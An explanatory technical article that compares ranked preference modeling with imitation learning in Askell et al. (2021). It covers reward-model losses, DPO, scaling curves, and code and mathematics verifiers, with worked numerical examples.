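# Ranked preference modeling versus imitation learning in Askell et al. (2021)

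## How imitation learning and preference modeling each score an answer

Imitation learning and preference modeling are two ways of teaching a language model which answers are better than others. In imitation learning, developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them. In preference modeling, they collect pairs of answers, one better than the other, and train a model to give the better one a higher score. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2021, compares the two directly. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes and counted how often each picked the better answer. Preference modeling did clearly better on tasks whose answers lie on a scale of quality, such as summarization, and about as well as imitation learning on tasks whose answers are only right or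 wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and human feedback

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This teaches it to continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pre-trained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in online gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009.

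Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of text. Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest kind. The model still predicts the next token, but the training text consists of good answers. A preference model, or reward model, is a language model with its last stage changed so that it outputs a single numerical score for a whole answer.

Preference models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments about which answers are better and train a preference model on them. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes many answers, the preference model scores each one, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Today RLHF is part of a longer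 process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

OpenAI produced the best-known early success of this method. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. The team could not afford an equally expensive set of high-quality example summaries to train the imitation model, so the result did not settle how much of the gain came from the method rather than the labor spent on labels.

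Askell and colleagues named that result as one of their motivations and asked more generally, "When and how much does preference modeling improve on imitation learning?" They regarded preference modeling as more complicated and human feedback as potentially costly, so it was worth knowing when the improvement justifies the extra effort.

### The seven models

Every model in the comparison started from one of seven pre-trained Transformers. Their sizes increase by roughly a factor of four at each step: 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. All seven were pre-trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books, with about a tenth from Python code. The smallest has 4 layers and the largest 64, but all have the same ratio of width to depth. Pre-training the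 largest took about 4,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Because little else varied, a trend across the seven is fairly good evidence about the effect of size.

### How the preference model learns its score

To make a preference model, Askell and colleagues took a pre-trained model and added a value head, a small output layer that converts the model's internal state at one token into a single number, *r*. They placed it on the final token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the internal state at that token reflects both the prompt and the whole answer. They also found that adding a special token to mark the end of the text improved accuracy. One reason they suggested is that an extra word or two can reverse a statement's meaning, so it helps to mark clearly where the text ends.

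Training then runs pair by pair. The model scores the better answer and the worse answer separately, giving r_good and r_bad, and the training procedure computes a loss, a number that measures the error and that training tries to make small:

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Training averages this loss over a batch of pairs, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average, and repeats with the next batch.

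Suppose the model gives the better of two summaries a score of 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the better summary is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is log(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The size of the correction to the scores equals one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.31 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.69 for the reversed pair. Training therefore mostly corrects pairs that the model has in the wrong order or can barely separate.

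The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 0.8, so a single score can't be used to judge whether an answer is good. Chess ratings work the same way, and Askell and colleagues used the same loss elsewhere in their paper to fit chess-style Elo ratings to people's choices between models. On that scale, a gap of 0.8 is about 139 points.

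Askell et al. used the same preference modeling loss for every task, binary or ranked. When a dataset provided statements with labels, such as "true" or "false", they paired each statement followed by its correct label with the same statement followed by the wrong one. For code, they paired a function that passed its tests with one that failed. They acknowledged that it would be more natural in these binary cases to train a model to predict whether each answer is correct, but they kept the same loss so that they could use a single architecture throughout.

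Binary and ranked tasks therefore differ only in their data. In a binary task, an answer is either on the good side of every pair in which it could appear or on the bad side of every one. In a ranked task, a middling summary can beat a poor one and lose to an excellent one, so the scores have to be ordered along a scale. The boundary is not always sharp, because, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, whether code passes its tests is binary, while code quality looks more like a continuum.

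### How the imitation model gets a score

The imitation model trains only on the better answer in each pair. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, summed over the answer. Askell and colleagues left the prompt's tokens out of this sum in all their imitation runs, which significantly improved the baseline's results.

An imitation model has no value head and returns no score. To rank two answers with it, one has to use the probabilities it assigns to text. Askell and colleagues took the average log-probability per token:

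s = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model ranks a pair correctly if *s* is higher for the better answer. A language model whose own probabilities serve as the score is an implicit reward model.

The average matters because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Suppose a 10-token answer averages −1.5 per token and a 20-token answer averages −1.0. The totals are −15 and −20, so the sum favors the short answer even though the long one has the higher average. In the agreement tables of Stiennon and colleagues, log-probability under an imitation model with 6.7 billion parameters favored the longer of two summaries in only 28% of pairs, while human labelers favored the longer one in 54%. Averaging also has a drawback. Chen,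 Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that nobody has a clear way to sample text from length-averaged probabilities, so the average ranks answers by a different measure from the one used to generate them.

A more basic difficulty is that good answers alone don't show what makes other answers worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pre-trained models on the preferred answers from preference datasets. This did not significantly increase how often the models ranked the preferred answer first, which Chen and colleagues found unsurprising for the same reason.

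### When the commoner wording wins

An invented example shows how an imitation model can get a pair wrong. The question is why bread goes stale. The better answer is "Its starch crystallizes." The worse one is "It dries out.", which is a common belief but not the main cause, since bread goes stale in a sealed bag too. Treat each word and each full stop as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

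| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starch crystallizes. | 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.90 | −7.01 | −1.75 |
| It dries out. | 0.50, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | −2.23 | −0.56 |

The imitation model scores the worse answer much higher because its words are the ones that most often follow such a question, not because of its length. A preference model that gave the better answer 1.2 and the worse one 0.4 would rank them correctly. Its training compares better answers with worse ones and rewards whatever distinguishes them, whether or not the wording is common.

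Stiennon and colleagues attributed the same weakness to the training objective, because maximizing the likelihood of human text does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified a related problem in which different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", must share a fixed amount of probability. A model could put 60% of its probability on the starch explanation, spread over twelve phrasings at 5% each, and 30% on the drying explanation in a single phrasing. Each starch answer would then score lower than the drying answer, although the starch explanation has twice the total probability.

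Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting for this by comparing how likely each answer is given the question with how likely it is in that kind of task without the question. If the starch answer had a log-probability of −12 without the question and the drying answer had one of −5, the question would raise the starch answer by 5.0 and the drying answer by only 2.8, so the starch answer would correctly rank higher. Askell and colleagues used a similar correction elsewhere in their paper, on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reported that it made a significant difference there. For the comparison with preference modeling, they used the plain average. Some of the gap they found may therefore be due to the scoring rule rather than to imitation learning itself, but it is hard to say how much without rerunning the tests.

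### What the accuracy figures measure

Askell and colleagues measured how accurately each model picks the better answer. For summaries, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the summary that a person preferred above the other, and guessing would yield 50%. For code, they ranked sampled functions by score and checked how often the top one passed its tests.

When labels come from human judgment, no score can be expected to match them perfectly, because labelers disagree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues, whose summary comparisons became one of the ranked tasks, reported that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They also made an early comparison of the two kinds of score, using pairs of summaries written by a small imitation model. A preference model with 6.7 billion parameters matched the labelers' choices 71% of the time, and log-probability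 under an imitation model of the same size matched them 62% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other on 69% of those same comparisons. The nine-point difference between the scores is therefore larger than it looks, because disagreement among labelers leaves little room for improvement above 71%.

Askell and colleagues did not compare the quality of text written by policies trained in the two ways, and they ran no reinforcement learning. They expected better preference models to produce better policies but did not test this in the paper. The ranking test also favors preference models, because ranking is all they do, while imitation models are trained to write and only later used to rank.

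A model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them. Chen and colleagues measured both abilities while training a model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate preference model. Early in training, the model's ranking accuracy rose together with the share of its answers that an automated judge preferred to a baseline. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but that share fell.

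## Ranked tasks, where preference modeling did better

Askell and colleagues classified three of their nine datasets as ranked, and preference modeling beat imitation learning on all three. But some fit that label better than others, which affects how far the result generalizes.

### The three datasets

Askell and colleagues took human comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, called the dataset Learn to Summarize, and split it into about 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. They regarded it as the defining example of a ranked task, because no summary is simply correct but one of any two is usually better. They described preference modeling as "far better" than imitation learning on this task. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 29,000 test pairs the standard error on an accuracy figure is only about 0.3 percentage points.

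HellaSwag tests common sense. The model reads a description of an event and picks the most sensible continuation from a short list. Askell and colleagues made each preference pair from the continuation labeled correct and a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Utilitarianism is a dataset from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Each item describes two similar scenarios, and the model has to pick the one that is more pleasant for the person in it. Preference modeling did significantly better than imitation learning on Utilitarianism and about as well on the other four ETHICS datasets, which have right-or-wrong labels. This is the closest the paper comes to a controlled comparison of ranked and binary tasks, because all five datasets belong to one benchmark. However, the binary datasets also differ in format, since they attach a label to a statement, while Utilitarianism ranks two free-standing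 texts.

HellaSwag is the hardest of the three to defend as a ranked task. Each question has one labeled answer, which is always the good side of a pair, and the other answers are always the bad side, as in a binary task. Askell and colleagues conceded that the boundary between ranked and binary tasks is not always sharp, but they counted HellaSwag as ranked because the labeled continuation is only the most sensible one available, not the only correct one.

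Another problem with HellaSwag is that language models wrote all the wrong continuations. A preference model could therefore gain accuracy by learning to recognize machine-written text, while an imitation model never sees any in training. A later experiment in the paper suggests that this matters. Askell and colleagues gave some preference models extra training on pairs of Reddit comments, one by a person and one by a model. Those models did significantly better on HellaSwag than models whose extra training used only human comments. They suspected that HellaSwag's machine-written continuations were the reason.

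### How the gap changed with model size

Askell and colleagues report most of these results only as curves. For HellaSwag, Learn to Summarize and each ETHICS dataset, they plot the accuracy of both methods against model size. A summary chart shows the preference model's accuracy minus the imitation model's, so a point above zero means that preference modeling did better, and a rising line means that its advantage grew with model size. The chart has a light line for each dataset and dark lines for the ranked and binary averages. The ranked average is clearly above zero and tends to rise, while the binary average stays close to zero.

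The averages show which method did better more reliably than they show by how much, because accuracies on different datasets aren't directly comparable. For example, random guessing is right 50% of the time on pairs of summaries, but less often on HellaSwag's multiple-choice questions.

The paper claims from these curves that preference modeling performs "much better" on ranked tasks, which holds for all three datasets. It also claims that preference modeling "often scales more favorably", meaning that its advantage grows with model size. This second claim is less well supported, and its wording varies from "somewhat better" in the introduction to "significantly better" in the caption of the summary chart. When Askell and colleagues discuss the datasets one by one, they make an explicit claim about scaling only for HellaSwag, so the evidence on scaling comes mainly from the dataset that fits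 the ranked category least well.

Some widening of the gap with model size would also be unsurprising. If the smallest models are close to guessing under either method, the gap starts near zero and can grow only once the models are large enough to do the task. Three datasets are too few to show how often the gap widens on ranked tasks in general, and Askell and colleagues called for further work.

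### Does imitation fail because it copies mediocre answers?

Askell and colleagues found the result fairly intuitive, but called the size of the gains "rather stark". They argued that developers who use imitation learning on ranked data must either keep only the very best answers, which leaves little to train on, or train the model to copy many lower-quality answers.

Suppose, for example, that people rank four summaries of the same post from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The summaries make six pairs, and the imitation model trains on the better summary in each pair.

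| Summary | Pairs in which it is better | Share of training examples | Log-probability if the model learns those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/6 | −1.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Lowest |

If the model learned these frequencies exactly, it would rank all six pairs correctly, even though half of its training examples were not the best summary. If it were trained only on summary 1, it would get the three pairs containing that summary right but have to guess on the other three, for an average accuracy of 75%. Training on mediocre answers therefore doesn't, by itself, prevent a model from learning the ranking.

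The trouble is that real summaries seldom recur. If each one appears about once, a mediocre summary that beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent summary that beat a good one. The model has to generalize from features that many summaries share, and the frequency of those features depends on more than quality. Suppose that a kind of summary *y* makes up a share p(y) of all summaries and wins a share w(y) of its comparisons. If the pairs are random, its share among the winners is:

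2 × p(y) × w(y)

An imitation model learns this product, but a good ranking needs only w(y). Suppose bland summaries are ten times as common as precise ones but win a third of their comparisons, while precise ones win two thirds. Bland summaries will still be five times as common among the winners, so an imitation model will tend to score them higher. Among the losers, they will be twenty times as common. A preference model is trained on both groups, so it can learn that bland summaries tend to be worse.

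*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives more direct evidence that imitating weak answers does harm. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 models on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead raised the average to 64.5.

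They also ran a simpler test that counted the bold headings in a model's answers, which initially averaged 5.9. After the model imitated answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings over two, it rose to 81.1, and the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The three-over-two pairs evidently taught the model to use more headings without teaching it to stop at three. Both experiments measured what models wrote, not how well they ranked answers, so the results support Askell et al.'s explanation only indirectly.

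### Two differences between the methods

Preference modeling differs from imitation learning in two ways. A preference model is trained on the worse answer as well as the better one, and it scores text with a single number from a value head instead of the text's probability. Either difference could produce the gap. DPO helps to separate them because it also trains on both answers but scores text using probabilities, as imitation learning does.

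| Method | Sees the worse answer in training? | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | No | Probability of the text |
| DPO | Yes | Probability of the text |
| Preference model | Yes | Value head |

DPO defines the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as:

r(x, y) = β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, and β is a constant. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before DPO training. The loss is the same as a preference model's. The trained model is then both an implicit reward model and a policy that can write answers.

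Suppose β is 0.1. Training raises the log-probability of the better answer from −40 to −36 and lowers that of the worse answer from −30 to −33. The scores are 0.4 and −0.3, so the implicit reward model ranks the pair correctly. But the worse answer is still more probable, so ranking by log-probability alone would get the pair wrong. Chen and colleagues found that such errors are common. When they ranked answers by likelihood, most leading preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They concluded that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

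Training on worse answers alongside better ones can still help a great deal. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,540 preference pairs, once by imitating the preferred answers and once with DPO. The pairs tested whether answers kept to the documents provided and declined to answer when the documents were insufficient. They scored both versions by log-probability. On 373 general test pairs, accuracy rose from 56.8% before training to 60.3% with imitation and to 72.7% with DPO. On 156 legal pairs, it rose from 56.4% to 58.3% with imitation and to 91.7% with DPO.

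These figures probably overstate the benefit for ranked tasks. Franzone and colleagues tuned the training settings for DPO and reused them for imitation. Their imitation loss also covered the prompt, although Askell and colleagues had found that leaving it out worked better. Training pairs about declining to answer outnumbered pairs about completeness by 25 to 1, and whether to decline is close to a binary question. For completeness, which is more a matter of degree, the DPO model scored only 50% on question answering and 44.7% on summarization.

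The value head also seems to help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of scoring the kind of summaries that Askell and colleagues used, each starting from the same model and using the same pairs. The version with a value head did best on held-out pairs, followed by a version that used log-probability without a reference model, and then the DPO score. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

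Published models show a similar difference. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy of 62% to 70% for four preference models and 55% for a DPO model on a benchmark of varied preferences. Those models had different training data, so the value head may not account for the whole difference.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this remaining gap in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained preference models and implicit reward models using the same starting models, data and loss, and traced the difference to how each score depends on individual tokens.

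When training raises a preference model's score for one answer, it also raises the scores of answers with similar internal states. Those states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase's score tends to rise too. In an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on which tokens the answers contain. If two words could fill the same position, making one more probable takes probability away from the other. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase, much as different wordings of one idea compete for probability in the example from Holtzman and colleagues.

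Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a controlled test. They trained preference models and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers reworded both sets of answers, for example replacing "yes" with "absolutely", the preference models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

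The authors then trained on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. These are average accuracies over six starting models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Preference model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
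| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Among models trained on chat, preference models scored about 11 points higher than imitation models on held-out chat, but lower on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model scored close to chance on chat and code.

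Askell and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so the held-out rows are the closest match to their experiment. The value head may well have helped them on summaries, but it is unclear how much, because the 11-point gap comes from different data and their imitation models, unlike these implicit reward models, had never trained on a worse answer.

### Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

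Swamy and colleagues offer another explanation, which starts from a puzzle. They found that training a preference model and then using it to train the policy produced better summaries than training the policy directly on the same human judgments. Yet the preference model adds no new human judgments, and they proved that both methods should produce the same policy under idealized assumptions.

Askell et al. argue that judging is often simpler than writing. A reader can notice that a summary omits the main event without being able to write a good summary. If simple rules for judging need fewer examples to learn, a preference model can find one from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule. They argue that a score built from token probabilities loses this advantage, because to assign the right probability to each token, a model must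 in effect account for every way the answer could continue, which is as hard as learning to write it.

They tested this on tasks where the advantage should disappear. On two-word summaries, which need little planning, the extra preference model raised the policy's win rate by only about one percentage point. It brought no improvement when they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference. Judging a summary that way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. On ordinary summaries, however, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points across different amounts of training data.

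Swamy and colleagues use this hypothesis to explain both the better policies and the better ranking accuracy of models with a value head. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why policies trained directly with DPO do worse, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank less accurately.

They argue that a DPO score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training, not on how high it is. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.7 requires the probability of correct answers to grow by a factor of at most e^7, or about 1,100. If that probability started at one in a billion, it would still be only about one in a million, so the model could recognize a correct answer but almost never produce one.

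Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. On new networks of ten points, the preference model picked the valid route over an invalid one 98.0% of the time, and the implicit reward model did so 99.3% of the time. When they asked the implicit reward model to write routes itself, it produced no correct ones.

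This shows that a model can learn to rank answers by the probabilities it assigns them without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing could still slow learning on a task like summarization, where quality is a matter of degree. But sensitivity to wording seems to explain the ranking gap better. It accounts for the failures on paraphrases and is consistent with preference models losing their advantage on unfamiliar subjects.

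None of these explanations is specific to ranked tasks. The preference models in Askell et al. (2021) also trained on worse answers and used a value head on the binary tasks, yet they gained little over imitation learning there.

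## Binary tasks, where the two came out level

Six of the nine datasets have answers that are either right or wrong: Code Correctness, Lambada, and the ETHICS datasets on commonsense morality, deontology, justice and virtue. Askell and colleagues found that preference modeling and imitation learning ranked answers about equally well on all six. Code Correctness, which they built, is the most informative of the six because a function can be right or wrong in many ways.

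### Code that passes or fails its tests

The team collected about 500,000 Python functions from public GitHub repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They kept each function's definition and docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and discarded the rest of the code. Code models with up to 13 billion parameters each wrote eight new versions, which the team then tested. The preference model trained on pairs of one passing and one failing version, and the imitation model trained on passing versions alone. Because models wrote both versions in every pair, the preference model couldn't gain accuracy by recognizing machine-written text, as it could have on HellaSwag.

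For the test, code models wrote 100 versions of each held-out function, and both methods ranked them. Askell and colleagues left out the 52-billion-parameter model because generating so much code with it took too much computation.

They measured best-of-k accuracy, which is the chance that the highest-scoring of k randomly drawn versions passes its tests. For one function with N ranked samples, the formula is:

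accuracy at k = Σ c(i) × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

The sum runs over the ranks i from 1 to N. The term c(i) is 1 if the sample at rank i passes and 0 if it fails, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sample at rank i is the highest-ranked of k samples only if the other k − 1 all rank below it, which can happen in C(N − i, k − 1) ways.

Suppose a model ranks four samples right, wrong, right, wrong. There are six ways to draw two of them. The sample at rank 1 comes out on top in three of those draws, the one at rank 2 in two, and the one at rank 3 in one. Ranks 1 and 3 are right, so accuracy at k = 2 is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. Other rankings of two right and two wrong samples give different curves:

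| Ranking, best to worst | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the last row, accuracy falls as k grows, because a larger draw is more likely to include the wrong answer that the model ranks first. Some of the paper's curves also don't rise steadily, which Askell and colleagues called a robustness failure of preference modeling. A preference model can rank code well on the whole and still give its highest scores to code that fails.

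### Why a label is easy to imitate

In Lambada, a model must supply the word that completes a passage. The imitation model trained on the correct words, and the preference model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect words sampled from models of various sizes. Each method then ranked 100 sampled answers per passage, with similar results. Askell and colleagues noted that imitation was a very strong baseline because the task is close to what models learn in pre-training.

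The four ETHICS datasets contain questions such as whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a character shows a certain trait. On three of the datasets, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two methods to come out level on ETHICS. The imitation model learns to produce the correct label after a statement, and its loss is −log p(right). Suppose each label is one token and the model puts almost all its probability on the two labels. If z_right and z_wrong are the model's raw outputs for them, before it converts these into probabilities, then:

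−log p(right) = log(1 + e^(z_wrong − z_right))

This is the preference model's loss with raw outputs in place of scores. The imitation model trains only on the right label, but making that label more likely also makes the wrong one less likely. Lambada is similar, since raising the probability of the correct word takes probability from all the others. By contrast, a model can learn to write good summaries without learning much about what makes others bad.

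That argument covers five of the six datasets, but not Code Correctness, where many different functions pass and many fail. The pairwise loss may have held the preference models back on code. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a preference model only has to put answers in the right order. An ordinary classifier, which judges each answer as good or bad by itself, can do that too, and they found such classifiers effective in a study of more than 12,000 training runs. Nobody appears to have repeated the Code Correctness comparison with such a classifier, so it is unclear whether the loss made a difference.

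### Verifiers for school mathematics

In October 2021, shortly before the Anthropic paper, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported large gains from using a classifier of this kind on another right-or-wrong task. Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The team trained a model to imitate worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one by its final answer. They then trained a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct. On each test problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

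With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone. OpenAI reported that its system solved 55% of the test problems, nearly twice as many as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. The verifier did not help with few training problems, probably because it memorized their answers, but it improved more than imitation did as the training set grew. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the 175-billion-parameter imitation model would need at least 100 times as much data to solve 80% of the problems.

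Askell and colleagues suggested that their result differed because their imitation baseline was much stronger. Cobbe's team had only thousands of mathematics problems, whereas the code models had trained on millions of Python files before the experiment. This training added 100 billion tokens of Python after general pre-training.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by varying how much Python the models had seen. Later work on GSM8K suggests that the explanation is incomplete. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.6% to 68.2% after it was trained to imitate a large set of synthetic problems and solutions. Adding a verifier then raised the accuracy above 80%, so a verifier can still help a model that has already had a lot of relevant imitation training.

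The two 2021 papers also made different comparisons. Cobbe and colleagues compared the verifier's pick from 100 solutions with a single solution from the imitation model, whereas Askell's team had both methods rank a pool of 100 samples. Some of the verifier's advantage in mathematics therefore came from having 100 attempts to choose from. The verifier also learned from about 750,000 marked solutions, while the imitation model learned from 7,500 worked ones. Ranking the same 100 solutions by the imitation model's log-probability would show how much the learned score itself contributed. Without that test, the mathematics result doesn't contradict the finding on code.

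The verifier did show a weakness similar to the one on code. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions rose to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

### Later comparisons on right-or-wrong tasks

Recent work on code and other checkable tasks often trains the policy using an exact checker, such as a set of tests, instead of a learned score. These experiments show whether such training improves on imitation, but not whether a preference model ranks answers better than log-probability does.

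*CodeScaler* (2026) examines how to choose training pairs for models that score code. A model trained to treat only solutions that passed every test as good did better than one that also accepted solutions passing more than 70% of the tests, both at picking the best of many samples and when used to train a policy. The paper attributes the difference to noise, since solutions that pass most tests may still contain logical errors. Both versions sorted solutions into just two groups, so the comparison did not test ranking them by the share of tests passed.

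*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using an exact checker. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, rewarding a policy for the share of tests it passed sped up early learning but did little to raise final performance. By the end of training, the policy did slightly better when it had one attempt at a problem and worse when it had many.

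Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared reinforcement learning directly with imitation. Their tasks involved diagnosing faults in AI training jobs, and an exact checker gave partial credit. In a pilot, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.311 before training, 0.314 after 15 steps of reinforcement learning, and 0.785 after one pass through 1,200 correct answers. Fifteen steps is very few, so they ran a longer experiment with 60 steps of reinforcement learning and two passes of imitation:

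| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Imitation only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Imitation accounted for nearly all the improvement. On the task types Sagtani and Garg chose in advance for their main test, adding reinforcement learning brought no detectable gain on the hard set and 0.33 percentage points on the unfamiliar set.

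They suggest that the model's remaining errors were too consistent for reinforcement learning to correct. Their algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. If all eight contain the same mistake, they score the same and the algorithm learns nothing from them. After imitation, 160 of the 200 hard tasks still had imperfect scores, and on 95 of these the model's three test answers all scored the same. But the conditions also favored imitation, because the program that generated the tasks supplied perfect demonstrations and 60 steps is still a short run.

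Reinforcement learning did better than imitation in an experiment with a learned verifier. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow precise instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points. A language model turned each training prompt into a checklist, another with 20 billion parameters judged each item, and the trained model's reward was the share of items it satisfied. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 73.89 to 84.20, while imitating answers from a 120-billion-parameter model raised it to 81.93. On a mathematics test, imitation lowered the model's score by 4 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 2.

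Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation on IFEval depended on how the verifier scored answers. When the 20-billion-parameter verifier gave one yes-or-no judgment on the whole answer, reinforcement learning scored 80.80, slightly below imitation. With a 120-billion-parameter verifier, a single judgment led to a score of 85.58, about the same as the checklist's 85.00. An exact checker did best, at 88.92. This suggests that partial credit can make up for a weak verifier, even when the final test is pass or fail.

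Both experiments measured the text that policies generated, not ranking accuracy. They suggest that the value of reinforcement learning on such tasks depends on the demonstrations and the policy's starting ability. Sagtani and Garg had perfect demonstrations and a model that initially scored low, whereas Dash and colleagues had imperfect demonstrations from a stronger model, and their policy already followed most instructions.

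### Why binary data worked better for pre-training

Preference models did little better than imitation learning on binary data, but binary data worked better than ranked data for preference model pre-training (PMP). PMP is an extra stage of training on millions of public preference pairs, before fine-tuning on a small set of human judgments. Askell and colleagues introduced it because human judgments are expensive, and a preference model that has already learned something about quality should need fewer of them.

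They drew the pairs from three sources:

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on votes and acceptance |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism |

A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An unaccepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, so it ranked above an accepted answer with 1 upvote, which scored 2.

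Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on summaries, HellaSwag and ETHICS. With only 500 pairs, PMP on all three sources together significantly improved the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less.

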